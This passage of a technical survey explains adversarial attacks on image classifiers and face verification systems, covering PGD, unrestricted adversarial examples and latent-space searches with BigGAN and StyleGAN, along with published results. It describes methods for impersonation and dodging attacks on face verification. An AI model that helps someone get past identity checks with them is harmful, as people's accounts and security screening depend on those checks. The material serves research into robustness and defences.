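# Image generators such as BigGAN and StyleGAN as a means of attacking classifiers and face verification systems

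## Adversarial examples, image generators and face verification

An image classifier is a neural network that takes a picture and returns a label, such as "ostrich" or "bicycle". A face verification system takes two pictures of faces and decides whether they show the same person. Both do well on ordinary photographs but fail on pictures made to fool them. Attackers usually make such a picture by altering the pixels of a photograph very slightly. They can also use an image generator, which turns a short list of numbers into a realistic picture. The attacker adjusts the numbers until the system under attack, called the victim model, gets the picture wrong while it still looks ordinary to people. Most of the work on this idea uses the generators BigGAN, for pictures of everyday objects, and StyleGAN, for faces.

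### Small changes to a photograph

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues introduced the term "adversarial example" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They took an image $x$ that a network classified correctly, picked a wrong label, and searched for the smallest change $r$ that made the network give $x + r$ that label. With changes that a person can hardly see, they got AlexNet, a classifier for the ImageNet collection of categorized photographs, to label a row of unrelated photographs "ostrich". The average distortion over 64 such images was about 0.0065, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1. Random noise reduces accuracy far less. When they added noise with a standard deviation of 1 to handwritten digits, the images were barely legible, but a classifier still got about half of them right. Adversarial changes roughly a sixteenth of that size brought its accuracy to zero.

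Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, blamed the weakness on how close to linear these networks are, and derived a one-step attack from that view. Let $L(\theta, x, y)$ be the loss, a number that grows as a model with weights $\theta$ does worse on image $x$ with true label $y$. The gradient of the loss with respect to $x$ gives, for every pixel, the direction of change that raises the loss. The attack moves every pixel by the same small amount $\varepsilon$ in that direction:

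$$x_{adv} = x + \varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y))$$

This is a norm-bounded attack, which adds a pixel change whose size stays below a fixed limit. The choice of norm matters because it determines how that size is measured. The $\ell_\infty$ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value, the $\ell_2$ norm is Euclidean distance, and $\ell_0$ is the number of values that change.

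One step turned out to be too weak a test; as *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) recounts, it underestimates how vulnerable a model is in the worst case. The standard attack is now projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put at the centre of the field. PGD starts at a random point within the limit and takes many small steps of size $\alpha$. Whenever a step leaves the allowed region around the original image, the attack moves the result back to the nearest allowed point, an operation $\Pi$ called projection:

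$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\right)$$

Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several test images. The runs ended at different points but with very similar loss values, which led the team to conjecture that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better than PGD. The conjecture is unproven, but it has held up well enough that *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) describes PGD as the standard benchmark attack for testing defences.

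Defenders could also use PGD for adversarial training, which replaces each training image with its attacked version so that the model learns to label the worst case within the limit. The usual measure of success is robust accuracy, the share of attacked inputs that the model still labels correctly. In 2017, Mądry and colleagues' best networks reached 89% on handwritten digits and 46% on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes.

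### What the attacker can see

Those two figures assume the white-box setting, in which the attacker can read the victim model's weights and compute its gradients. In the black-box setting, the attacker can do neither and has two options. One is to submit images and use the outputs to find an adversarial example by trial and error. The other, called transfer, is to compute the adversarial example on a different model and hope that it also fools the victim.

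Szegedy and colleagues found the first evidence of transfer, which can be uneven. They trained two small digit networks that differed only in size, and neither made any errors on the training digits. Adversarial digits computed for the larger network fooled the smaller one 20.3% of the time, while those computed for the smaller network fooled the larger one 6.6% of the time. Larger random noise fooled neither. Later work found transfer between models with different architectures and training data and, according to *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018), even from a neural network to a decision tree. Transferred attacks are usually weaker than direct ones, so a success rate is hard to interpret without knowing which kind of attack produced it. The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues, for example, kept 64% accuracy against transferred attacks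 and 46% against direct ones.

### Dropping the size limit

Keeping the change small enough ensures that the true label stays the same, so nobody needs to check it. But a real attacker has no reason to respect this limit. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, complained that most papers on defences studied "abstract, toy games" with no link to a specific security concern. Song, Shu and colleagues (2018), in *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models*, gave the example of a stop sign. Someone who wants to mislead a car could put stickers on an existing sign, but could also make a new one with a different font or a smaller size. The new sign need not be close to any photograph in a dataset, as long as people recognise it as a stop sign and the classifier labels it as something else.

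Song and colleagues turned this into a definition. Let $\mathcal{O}$ be the set of images that look realistic to people, $o(x)$ the label that people give to image $x$, and $f(x)$ the label that the classifier gives. The unrestricted adversarial examples are then

$$A_u = \{x \in \mathcal{O} : o(x) \neq f(x)\}$$

The older, perturbation-based kind needs a set $\mathcal{T}$ of test images and a limit $\varepsilon$:

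$$A_p = \{x \in \mathcal{O} : \exists x' \in \mathcal{T},\ \|x - x'\| \leq \varepsilon,\ f(x') = o(x') = o(x) \neq f(x)\}$$

In words, $x$ is close to a test image $x'$ that the classifier labels correctly, people give both images the same label, and the classifier gets $x$ wrong. $A_u$ requires only the last part, $o(x) \neq f(x)$, so every norm-bounded adversarial example is also an unrestricted one. The reverse does not hold, since the new stop sign may not be close to any image in $\mathcal{T}$.

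A defence could therefore remove every member of $A_p$ for some $\varepsilon$ and leave the rest of $A_u$ untouched. Its guarantee would be genuine but would not cover the manufactured sign. $A_u$ is also broad enough to include ordinary photographs that the classifier gets wrong with no attacker involved, so producing a member of $A_u$ is not by itself proof of a clever attack.

Without the size limit, people have to decide the true label. Brown, Carlini and colleagues (2018), who arrived at the same name independently, proposed a contest around this problem in *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples*. Defenders would submit a model that sorts pictures into birds and bicycles and may abstain when unsure. An attacker would win with any picture that all the human judges agreed was clearly one of the two but the model confidently classified as the other. They chose this simple task because people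 can answer it reliably for an arbitrary image. Human judgement is less reliable for finer distinctions, such as those between similar breeds of dog.

### Generators and the image manifold

Dropping the limit also leaves the attacker with a search problem. A colour image of 1024 by 1024 pixels is a list of about 3.1 million numbers, and almost every combination of values looks like static. Images that people would accept as photographs occupy a tiny part of that space. Researchers call this part the image manifold, after the mathematical term for a smooth surface of few dimensions inside a space of many. To search it, the attacker needs a way to move from one image to another without leaving the manifold.

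Generative adversarial networks (GANs) supply an approximate one. Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, trained two networks against each other. The generator $G$ takes a list of random numbers $z$, the latent code, and turns it into an image $G(z)$. The discriminator $D$ takes an image and estimates the probability that it came from the training data and not from the generator. The paper compares the generator to counterfeiters and the discriminator to the police. Training alternates between the two, and both act on the same quantity:

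$$\min_G \max_D \; \mathbb{E}_x[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_z[\log(1 - D(G(z)))]$$

The discriminator's updates push this value up by improving how well it separates real images from generated ones, and the generator's updates push it down by producing images that pass as real. In theory, with enough capacity, the game ends when the generator reproduces the distribution of the training data and the discriminator outputs ½ for every image. In practice, training stops well short of that. After training, the generator can produce new images from new codes without the discriminator. It is also differentiable, so one can compute how each number in the code affects each pixel, and a white-box latent search depends on this.

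Zhu, Krähenbühl and colleagues (2016) made the link to the manifold explicit in *Generative Visual Manipulation on the Natural Image Manifold*. They wanted photo-editing software in which a clumsy brush stroke would still leave a plausible shoe or handbag. They therefore treated the set of images a GAN can produce, $\{G(z)\}$, as a stand-in for the manifold and allowed edits only within it. They chose this set because the samples looked good and because a short distance between two latent codes usually meant that the two images looked alike. To edit an existing photograph, they first found the code whose image was closest to it, a step now known as GAN inversion.

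An attacker can also use this constraint, since an image that stays within $\{G(z)\}$ should keep looking natural while the victim model makes an error. These errors differ in kind from those that PGD finds. *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018) reports that ordinary adversarial examples leave the data manifold, but that others exist on it and a generative model can find them. How far one can trust the reported success rates depends partly on how closely the generator's output follows the true manifold.

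### BigGAN

In 2014 GANs produced small, blurry pictures. *Large Scale GAN Training for High Fidelity Natural Image Synthesis* (Brock, Donahue and Simonyan, 2018) scaled the method up to ImageNet at resolutions of up to 512 by 512 pixels. Its generator, BigGAN, takes a class label, such as a breed of dog, and a latent code that determines everything else about the picture. This is convenient for an attacker because the label fixes in advance what the picture is supposed to show.

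BigGAN builds an image in stages, from a coarse grid to a fine one, and its two inputs, a class label and a latent code, both act at many of these stages. The network turns the class label into a vector, cuts the latent code into chunks, one for each resolution, and joins each chunk to the class vector. The result sets the scale and offset of the features at that stage. Separate chunks of the code therefore influence layout and texture. A deeper variant, BigGAN-deep, uses the whole code at every stage instead.

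Brock and colleagues also found a way to trade variety for quality after training. During training, each number in the code comes from a normal distribution. Redrawing every number that falls too far from zero after training makes the images more convincing but more alike. They called this the truncation trick. It implies that codes far from zero tend to give worse pictures, so an attack that moves far through latent space may end at an image that no longer shows its class clearly.

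### StyleGAN and its latent spaces

Karras, Laine and Aila (2018), in *A Style-Based Generator Architecture for Generative Adversarial Networks*, changed how the latent code enters the generator. In StyleGAN, a mapping network of eight layers converts the latent code $z$, 512 numbers, into a style vector $w$, also 512 numbers. A synthesis network of 18 layers then generates the image. It starts from the same learned block of numbers every time and doubles the resolution step by step, from 4 by 4 to 1024 by 1024 pixels, with two layers at each resolution. All differences between faces come from $w$ and random noise, which are fed into the synthesis network's layers rather than its input.

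At each layer the synthesis network holds a stack of feature maps, grids of numbers that record where some visual feature occurs. In the original design, the network shifts and rescales each map $x_i$ to mean zero and variance one, then applies a new scale $y_{s,i}$ and a new offset $y_{b,i}$, both computed from $w$:

$$\mathrm{AdaIN}(x_i, y) = y_{s,i}\,\frac{x_i - \mu(x_i)}{\sigma(x_i)} + y_{b,i}$$

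The normalisation removes the scale and offset from the previous layer, so each style affects only one step of generation before the next style replaces it. Karras and colleagues showed this by mixing the styles of two faces. Styles copied at the coarsest layers transferred pose, face shape and glasses. Those at the middle layers transferred smaller facial features and whether the eyes were open, and those at the finest layers transferred mainly colours and fine texture. The noise inputs, one grid of random numbers per layer, determine details such as where single hairs fall, and changing them does not affect pose or identity.

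The generator converts $z$ to $w$ because traits tend to vary along straighter lines in the space $\mathcal{W}$ of style vectors than in the space $\mathcal{Z}$ of codes. The codes $z$ must follow a fixed distribution, so if some combination of traits is rare in the training photographs, $\mathcal{Z}$ has to be warped to make it rare. $\mathcal{W}$ avoids this constraint because style vectors don't have to follow a fixed distribution.

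Normally all 18 layers receive the same $w$, but *Image2StyleGAN* (Abdal, Qin and Wonka, 2019) gave each layer its own vector. The resulting space, $\mathcal{W}^+$, has 18 × 512 = 9,216 dimensions. Abdal and colleagues were trying to find codes that would reproduce given photographs. They could not get reasonable results in $\mathcal{W}$, but in $\mathcal{W}^+$ the reproduced portraits were recognisable and only slightly smoothed. The generator also reproduced cats, cars and paintings, although it had been trained only on human faces. When the search started from the average face, the codes for portraits ended at a mean distance of about 31 from it, compared with 71 for cats and 104 for paintings. Abdal and colleagues guessed that the early layers still form something like a face and the later layers paint over it.

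The noise inputs add more freedom. *Image2StyleGAN++* (2019) optimised them as well, which raised the fidelity of reconstructions from about 20 to as much as 45 decibels, a roughly 300-fold reduction in mean squared error.

| What one changes | How many numbers | What it can reach |
|---|---|---|
| $z$ in $\mathcal{Z}$ | 512 | The faces that StyleGAN produces in normal use |
| $w$ in $\mathcal{W}$ | 512 | Those faces, plus images from vectors that the mapping network never outputs |
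| 18 vectors in $\mathcal{W}^+$ | 9,216 | Close copies of given portraits, and pictures that are not faces at all |
| Noise inputs | One grid per layer | Hair, pores and other fine detail |

The table shows a trade-off for an attacker. A larger space contains more pictures that fool the victim model, but those pictures are less certain to be natural faces. Freely adjusting the noise inputs comes close to editing pixels directly.

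### Why a public generator matters

In 2018, Song and colleagues had to train a generator on each of their datasets, two of digits and one of celebrity faces, before they could search a latent space. Few attackers could have done the same for ImageNet, where training each BigGAN took 128 to 512 cores of Google's specialised processors. But Brock and colleagues then published BigGAN's trained weights, as Karras and colleagues did for StyleGAN, so attackers could download these generators instead of training their own.

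Downloading the generator also gives the attacker full access to it, even if the victim model's details are hidden. "White-box" and "black-box" refer only to access to the victim. However, the attacker is constrained by the generator's limits. BigGAN generates only the classes it was trained on, and StyleGAN generates faces in a standard position. When Abdal and colleagues shifted a portrait sideways by 140 pixels before inverting it, the result could fail to be a valid face.

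### Face verification

A face verification system has to handle people who were not in its training data, so it cannot choose from a fixed list of labels as a classifier does. The attacks in this literature are based on the approach set out in *FaceNet* (Schroff, Kalenichenko and Philbin, 2015), where a network turns each face image into an embedding, which in *FaceNet* is a vector of 128 numbers with length one. Schroff, Kalenichenko and Philbin trained the network on triplets, each containing two photographs of one person and one of somebody else, and adjusted the weights until the matching pair was closer together than the mismatched pair by a set margin. To verify a pair of images, the system computes the squared distance between their embeddings, which runs from 0 for identical vectors to 4 for opposite ones, and accepts the pair as the same person if the distance does not exceed a threshold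 $d$.

Everything depends on where the threshold lies. Schroff and colleagues defined the false accept rate as the share of pairs of different people that the system wrongly accepts:

$$\mathrm{FAR}(d) = \frac{\text{pairs of different people with distance} \leq d}{\text{all pairs of different people}}$$

A lower threshold cuts this rate but rejects more genuine pairs. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which runs the best-known public tests, calls the two error rates the "false match rate" and "false non-match rate" (*Face Recognition Vendor Test*, 2020). Its tests for border checks are strict, and the vendor ROC (2025) reports its results on them at a false match rate of one in a million. An attack that works at a loose threshold may fail at a strict one, so a success rate against face verification should be reported with the false accept rate. The false accept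 rate measures chance confusions between ordinary photographs and doesn't estimate what someone can achieve by searching for a match.

In identification, unlike verification, the system compares one face with a whole gallery and returns the closest matches. Its error rates depend on how many people are enrolled, as the notation in NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2019) shows. At one false match per million comparisons, searching a gallery of 1.6 million people would return one or two strangers on average. Results for one task therefore do not carry over directly to the other.

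Attackers of face verification have two basic aims, dodging and impersonation. In dodging, the attacker pushes the distance between the embeddings of two images of the same person above the threshold, so the images fail to match. In impersonation, the attacker brings the distance for images of two different people below the threshold, so they match. *FACESEC* (2021) illustrates dodging with a wanted person trying to pass a security check, and impersonation with someone unlocking another person's laptop. Impersonation is usually harder because the embedding has to land near a particular point rather than just leave a neighbourhood. An attack can also combine the two aims. *Generalized Attacks on Face Verification Systems* (2023) classifies attacks by how many people the image should match and how many it should not. "Master faces", single images meant to match many people at once, are at one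 end of this classification.

In both cases the image must still look like the attacker to a human observer. *Rethinking Impersonation and Dodging Attacks on Face Recognition Systems* (2024) includes this requirement in its problem statement. A norm-bounded attack meets it almost automatically, because a faint pixel change does not alter who is in the picture. A generator, however, redraws the whole face. If the search changes the nose, jaw and eyes until the distance crosses the threshold, the picture may show somebody else, in which case the system is correct not to match it to the attacker.

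## How a generator's latent space is searched for misclassified images

A latent search feeds the output of the generator $G$ into the victim model $f$, so a change in the latent code $z$ can change the label $f(G(z))$. Early searches worked on small images of digits, buildings and faces. Later attacks with BigGAN and StyleGAN build on those searches.

### Random search around a photograph's code

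Zhao, Dua and Singh (2017), in *Generating Natural Adversarial Examples*, started from an existing image. They trained a GAN on unlabelled pictures, and with it an inverter $I$, a network that goes the other way, from an image to a code. For an image $x$ they computed the code $I(x)$ and looked for the nearest code that changed the victim's answer:

$$z^* = \arg\min_{z} \|z - I(x)\| \quad \text{such that} \quad f(G(z)) \neq f(x)$$

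The search draws thousands of random codes close to $I(x)$, generates an image from each and submits it to the victim. If no label changes, the next batch comes from slightly farther out. The search stops at the first distance where a label changes and keeps $z^*$, the code closest to $I(x)$ that changed the label. The adversarial image is $G(z^*)$. Another version starts with a wide range and narrows it by repeated halving, which gave similar results about four times as fast.

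Because this search needs only labels, it works even on classifiers that have no gradients. Zhao, Dua and Singh ran it on a random forest, which takes a vote among decision trees, and on LeNet, an early neural network for reading digits. Over 100 test digits, the adversarial codes lay at an average distance from the original codes of 1.24 for the forest and 1.61 for LeNet, the more accurate of the two. Each code had 64 numbers and a typical length of about 8, so the average move for LeNet was about a fifth of that length. Across 80 digit classifiers, fooling the more accurate ones also took larger moves. For this reason, Zhao and colleagues presented the method largely as a way to compare black-box classifiers.

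The search's weak point is that it can change an image's true label. The generator took no class as input, so nothing in the search prevented a 5 from turning into a genuine 3. Zhao and colleagues acknowledged assuming that a small enough move leaves the class unchanged. That assumption is doubtful for their pictures of churches and towers. To get a church labelled "tower", the search sharpened the roof, narrowed the building or turned a tree into a tower, and once a picture has gained a tower, the classifier's new answer is arguably right. A pilot study didn't settle whether the class was preserved, because it asked participants about naturalness and closeness to the original, not which digit they saw. They judged that the altered digits looked handwritten in 88% of cases for the random forest and 71% for LeNet.

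### Following the gradient

Random sampling spends most of its queries on codes that lead nowhere. In the white-box setting, the attacker can compute which way to go:

1. Draw a starting code $z^0$ from the distribution used in the generator's training, and choose the class $y$ that the picture should show.
2. Generate the image $x = G(z, y)$.
3. Run the victim model on $x$ and compute a loss that falls as the victim gets closer to a wrong label.
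4. Send the gradient of that loss back through the victim to the pixels, and from there through the generator to the code.
5. Move the code a small step against the gradient.
6. Repeat from step 2 until the victim gives the wrong label. If that hasn't happened after a fixed number of steps, start again with a new code.

Step 4 is the chain rule of calculus:

$$\nabla_z L = J_G(z)^{\top}\, \nabla_x L$$

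The gradient $\nabla_x L$ has one entry for every pixel value, and the matrix $J_G(z)$ records how much each pixel value changes with each number in the code. PGD applies $\nabla_x L$ to the pixels directly. Multiplying by $J_G(z)^{\top}$ removes the parts of the gradient that no small change to the code can produce, so a pattern of static that the generator cannot produce this way does not affect the step, even if the victim is sensitive to it.

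Song and colleagues used this loop in 2018 to produce the unrestricted adversarial examples they had defined. They chose an auxiliary classifier GAN (AC-GAN), whose generator takes a class label along with the code. Its training involves a third network beside the generator and the discriminator: an auxiliary classifier $c$, which learns to name the class of an image while the generator learns to make images that $c$ labels correctly. Their loss has three terms, with weights $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ that set how much the second and third count:

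$$L = L_0 + \lambda_1 L_1 + \lambda_2 L_2$$

The first term makes the image fool the victim. With $f(y \mid x)$ for the victim's confidence that image $x$ has label $y$, it is

$$L_0 = -\log f(y_{target} \mid G(z, y_{source}))$$

This term approaches zero as the victim classifier's confidence in the wrong label $y_{target}$ approaches 1. The attack is targeted because the attacker picks that label in advance. In an untargeted attack, any wrong label will do, so the term uses whichever one currently has the highest confidence.

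The second term keeps the code near its starting point:

$$L_1 = \frac{1}{m} \sum_{i=1}^{m} \max\{|z_i - z_i^0| - \varepsilon,\ 0\}$$

Each of the $m$ numbers in the code can move by up to $\varepsilon$ without penalty, and beyond that the penalty grows with the distance. This limit is soft, unlike the one in PGD, because a large enough gain in $L_0$ can outweigh the penalty. Song and colleagues included the penalty to keep the images varied, since without it every search for a given class might end at the same image.

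The third term uses the auxiliary classifier as a stand-in for a human judge:

$$L_2 = -\log c(y_{source} \mid G(z, y_{source}))$$

The loss term weighted by $\lambda_2$ is small when the classifier $c$ still assigns the image to its intended class. The team hypothesized that $c$ and the victim make largely unrelated errors, so an image that fools the victim but not $c$ probably belongs to that class. Their best-known results do not test this, because they set $\lambda_2$ to zero in every run on handwritten digits, where only the label input and the pull towards the starting latent code kept the image in its class.

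Wang, He and colleagues (2019), in *AT-GAN*, objected that an image can get the correct label from $c$ without looking realistic to people, so the method still depends on people checking its output. They also found it slow because every image needs its own search. They instead trained a copy of the generator to fool the victim from any starting code, while keeping each image close to the one the original generator makes from the same code. This replaces the search for each image with a round of training, which must be repeated for each new victim because it uses the victim's outputs.

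Song and colleagues also tried a noise-augmented variant, which adds a faint pattern to the generated image:

$$G(z, \tau, y) = G(z, y) + \varepsilon_{attack} \tanh(\tau)$$

The array $\tau$ has one number per pixel value, and the attacker optimises it together with $z$. Because $\tanh$ lies between −1 and 1, no pixel value changes by more than $\varepsilon_{attack}$. The method combines a latent search with a norm-bounded attack on the generated image. An ordinary norm-bounded attack is a special case in which a numbered list of test photographs replaces the generator. The code then only picks a photograph, leaving only $\tau$ to optimise.

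### Results against defended classifiers

Song and colleagues ran their searches against classifiers that had some protection against norm-bounded attacks. They trained their generators on all the images in each dataset, including the test images, while the classifiers were trained only on the training images. They justified this by assuming that attackers can get hold of many images, but someone who downloads a public generator has no control over which images it was trained on.

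Five workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, labelled each adversarial image, and the majority answer was used as the label. Workers could also answer that the image belonged to no class. This procedure gave the right label for 99.6% of ordinary handwritten digits. The workers agreed less often on the adversarial images, with all five giving the same answer for only about half of them, depending on the dataset.

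The search restarts from new latent codes until the attacked model misclassifies an image, so every finished image fools the model. The success rate is the share of finished images in which people still saw the intended class. It doesn't count the starting codes that failed.

In theory, the hardest targets were two certified defences for handwritten digits, by Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang and by Kolter and Wong. A certified defence comes with a proof that, for a stated share of images, no pixel change below some limit can alter the classifier's label. With pixel values from 0 to 1 and a limit of 0.1, the proofs capped the success rate of any norm-bounded attack at 35.0% and 5.8% respectively. Song and colleagues generated 1,000 untargeted examples per digit against each defence, without added noise, and succeeded 86.6% and 88.8% of the time. They did not claim to have broken the defences,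 whose guarantees still hold for pixel changes within the limit.

The rates behind these averages differ widely between digits. Nearly all the eights still looked like eights to most workers (96.8% and 96.3%), but only 48.3% and 57.3% of the ones still looked like ones. Perhaps a single stroke can't change much before it looks like something else.

PGD, a norm-bounded attack, can also beat these defences if it is allowed larger changes, so the team compared how conspicuous the two methods are at equal strength. They raised PGD's limit to 0.31 for the first defence and 0.2 for the second, which brought its success rate to 86.0% and 83.5%. Then they showed workers an adversarial digit beside a randomly chosen real one and asked which was synthetic. The workers picked out the PGD images 92.9% and 87.6% of the time and the generated ones 76.8% and 78.2% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.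 The generated digits were harder to spot but still far from indistinguishable from real ones, even though most had kept their class.

The other classifiers attacked had been adversarially trained: the digit network of Mądry and colleagues, a classifier for photographed house numbers, and one that sorts celebrity faces by gender. The attack on them was targeted, with 100 images for each pair of true class and intended wrong class.

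| Victim model | Accuracy on ordinary images | PGD success | Latent search success | Latent search with noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 98.4% | 10.4% | 85.2% | 85.0% |
| House numbers | 96.3% | 59.9% | 84.2% | 91.6% |
| Celebrity faces | 97.3% | 20.5% | 91.1% | 86.7% |

The PGD column shows that adversarial training had worked, at least for digits and faces. Song and colleagues warned that its rates are not directly comparable with those in the other two columns, because the PGD attacks were untargeted, which is easier, but had to stay within a small pixel change, which is harder. The rates also have different denominators. PGD starts from a fixed set of test images and can fail on any of them, while the latent search can discard a bad start and draw another. The table still establishes that all three victims misclassify many recognisable images, and that a gradient search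 finds them.

Adding noise helped with house numbers and seemed to hurt with faces. The difference for faces may be due to chance, because two classes give only two pairs, and therefore only about 200 images per method.

To measure transfer, the team tested other classifiers on the human-approved digits they had made to attack Mądry and colleagues' network. The table shows each classifier's accuracy.

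| Classifier | Ordinary digits | Latent search | Latent search with noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues' network (the one attacked) | 98.4% | 0% | 0% |
| The same design without adversarial training | 99.5% | 95.1% | 78.3% |
| ResNet without adversarial training | 99.3% | 92.7% | 73.8% |
| ResNet with adversarial training | 99.4% | 93.7% | 84.9% |
| Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang | 95.8% | 77.1% | 78.1% |
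| Kolter and Wong | 98.2% | 84.3% | 63.0% |

Without noise, the images transferred poorly to the three uncertified networks, which still classified more than 92% of them correctly. Much of the transfer in the last column probably comes from the noise, which could shift each pixel by up to 0.3, making it a fairly strong norm-bounded attack. Oddly, the certified classifiers did worse on the noise-free images than networks with no defence. An attacker without the target model's gradients therefore cannot rely on transfer from this kind of search, and later work developed ways to search the latent space using only the target model's outputs.

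### Why small steps in latent space suffice

Goodfellow and colleagues had explained norm-bounded adversarial examples by adding up many tiny changes in a nearly linear model. Song and colleagues carried the argument over to latent codes. Suppose the victim chooses between two classes according to whether a score $s$ is positive or negative. Near the starting code, one can approximate the generator and victim together by a linear function:

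$$s(G(z, y)) \approx w^{\top} z + b$$

Each weight $w_i$ measures how strongly the $i$-th number in the code affects the score. If the attacker moves every number by $\varepsilon$ in whichever direction helps, all the effects add up:

$$\Delta s = \varepsilon \sum_{i=1}^{m} |w_i|$$

If a latent code has 128 numbers, each with a weight of size 0.1, and each number moves by 0.2 in the direction that lowers the score, the score falls by 128 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 2.56. If the score is the logarithm of the odds of the right label, as in many classifiers, this lowers the classifier's confidence in that label from 90% to about 41% and changes its prediction.

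The code is now only 0.2 × √128, or about 2.3, from its start, which is small compared with √128, or about 11.3, the typical length of a code of 128 numbers drawn from the standard normal distribution. A step of the same length with randomly chosen signs would typically change the score by only about 0.23, because most of the coordinates' effects would cancel. Using the gradient is therefore much more effective than random sampling, and the advantage grows with the number of coordinates.

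The direction of the step also affects image quality. Codes drawn from a normal distribution in many dimensions nearly all have close to the typical length, so the generator is rarely trained on longer or shorter ones. A step of 2.3 at right angles to the code lengthens it from 11.3 to only 11.5, while the same step straight outwards lengthens it to 13.6, which fewer than one in a thousand random codes reach.

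Real networks are not linear, so the distance a search must cover has to be measured. In *Metrics and Methods for Robustness Evaluation of Neural Networks with Generative Models*, Buzhinsky, Nerinovsky and Tripakis (2020) ran PGD in latent space to find the smallest step that changed a classifier's prediction. The average step was 5 to 11% of the typical length of a latent code for classifiers that distinguished women from men or bedrooms from churches, and 30 to 37% for handwritten digits. The worked example's 20% is between these ranges. The measured figures are upper estimates because a gradient search can miss the closest error. The classifiers tested were small networks with few classes.

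The figure for digits is larger than the one from Zhao and colleagues' random search, although a gradient search ought to find shorter steps. This may be because Buzhinsky and colleagues trained a separate generator for each digit, so changing the latent code could not simply turn one digit into another.

Short steps in latent space do not guarantee clean pictures. In one setting, about half of the smallest successful steps on faces produced visible artifacts. On digits, the search lengthened the latent codes so much that they left the region the generators were trained on. Shrinking the code towards zero before the search improved the faces, much as BigGAN's truncation trick improves its samples.

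One of their comparisons is relevant to the results against adversarially trained models. They trained a face classifier on noisy images, as a substitute for adversarial training that needs less computation. This made the classifier about 3.5 times as hard to fool by changing pixels, but made no real difference to attacks in latent space. The smallest step that fooled the classifier was 9.6% of a typical code length with the noise training and 9.7% without it. Protection against pixel changes evidently doesn't always extend to changes in the latent code.

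All this shows that a small step can flip the victim's label. It leaves open whether the victim or the generator is to blame, because the step might also have changed what the picture shows. Song and colleagues argued that the generator is usually the steadier of the two. They considered a random matrix $W$ with $m$ inputs and $n$ outputs, whose entries are independent and no larger than $K$ in size. With probability $1 - \delta$, moving every input by at most $\varepsilon$ changes the outputs, on average, by no more than

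$$4\varepsilon K \sqrt{\frac{m\left(m \log 2 + \log \frac{1}{\delta}\right)}{n}} + \varepsilon K m$$

This bound gets smaller with fewer inputs and with more outputs. A generator turns a few numbers into thousands of pixel values, which a classifier reduces to a few scores. If both behaved like such matrices, a disagreement between them would more often be the classifier's mistake than the generator's.

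The argument is suggestive at best, because trained networks are not random matrices and the team acknowledged that they had no rigorous proof for non-linear functions. The bound also concerns the average change per pixel, and changing a few pixels is enough to turn a 1 into a 7. The human labels are better evidence. They support the conclusion for most digits but not for 1s, where the generator was at fault about as often as the victim classifier.

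### Starting from a real photograph

A random code gives a face that belongs to nobody in particular. Dodging and impersonation involve specific people, so the attacker first needs GAN inversion to find a code for a given photograph $x_0$:

$$z^* = \arg\min_{z} L(G(z), x_0)$$

The loss $L$ now measures how much the generated image differs from the photograph.

Direct optimisation finds a latent code that reproduces a given photograph. It uses the same loop as a latent search, but scores each generated image by comparing it with the photograph instead of using the victim model's output. Abdal and colleagues combined two comparisons in *Image2StyleGAN*. One is the squared difference between pixels, which did not reproduce photographs well on its own. The other, called a perceptual loss, compares the features that an image classifier computes from the two pictures. For faces, the search worked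 better when it started from the average face than from random numbers.

The freedom of $\mathcal{W}^+$ is still a problem here. When Abdal and colleagues erased the nose from a portrait, the optimised code reproduced the noseless face instead of filling in a nose.

A second problem appears only when one edits the code. In *Designing an Encoder for StyleGAN Image Manipulation*, Tov, Alaluf and colleagues (2021) generated a car from a code in $\mathcal{W}$ and then inverted the picture into the larger space. The new code gave nearly the same car, but when they applied the same edits to both codes, the cars from the inverted code came out warped. They called this the distortion-editability tradeoff. The farther a code lies from $\mathcal{W}$, the better it can match a photograph and the worse it responds to edits. StyleGAN learned to generate from $\mathcal{W}$, so its behaviour elsewhere is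 less orderly. *Delving StyleGAN Inversion for Image Editing* (2022) ranks a third space, $\mathcal{F}$, which consists of the generator's internal feature maps, as giving the closest reproductions and the poorest edits.

A trained encoder avoids the optimisation. Like the inverter of Zhao and colleagues, it is a network that has learned from many images to output a code in a single pass. Tov and colleagues' encoder, e4e, predicts one style vector plus a small offset for each further layer, and is trained to produce codes that resemble those from StyleGAN's mapping network. Its codes therefore stay close to $\mathcal{W}$ and can be edited well, but the generated images resemble the originals less closely. *Personalized Image Generation with Deep Generative Models* (2025) attributes such errors to encoders' limited ability to generalise to unseen images.

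Hybrid methods use an encoder to produce a rough code, then refine it by optimisation. Zhu and colleagues did this in their 2016 photo-editing software. Zhao and colleagues noticed that refining the inverter's code improved their adversarial examples. Refinement adds back some of the computation that the encoder saves, and without constraints it can move the code out of the region where edits work well.

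The remaining option is to change the generator. In *Pivotal Tuning for Latent-based Editing of Real Images*, Roich, Mokady and colleagues (2021) first found a code in $\mathcal{W}$, called the pivot, that gave a face roughly similar to the one in the photograph. They then kept the pivot fixed and adjusted the generator's weights until it reproduced the photograph. Because the pivot stays in $\mathcal{W}$, the face can still be edited well. However, tuning degrades the images that other codes produce, especially when the generator is tuned for several people. To limit this, they added a penalty for changing the images produced by codes around the pivot.

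Roich and colleagues compared four methods on 1,000 celebrity portraits. A face recognition network scored how similar each reproduction was to the original, with higher scores for closer matches. To measure how well the codes responded to editing, they applied the same pose change to each one and recorded how far the head turned.

| Method | Time per photograph | Identity similarity | Turn of the head |
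|---|---|---|---|
| Optimisation in $\mathcal{W}$ | About 1 minute | 0.80 | 15.0° |
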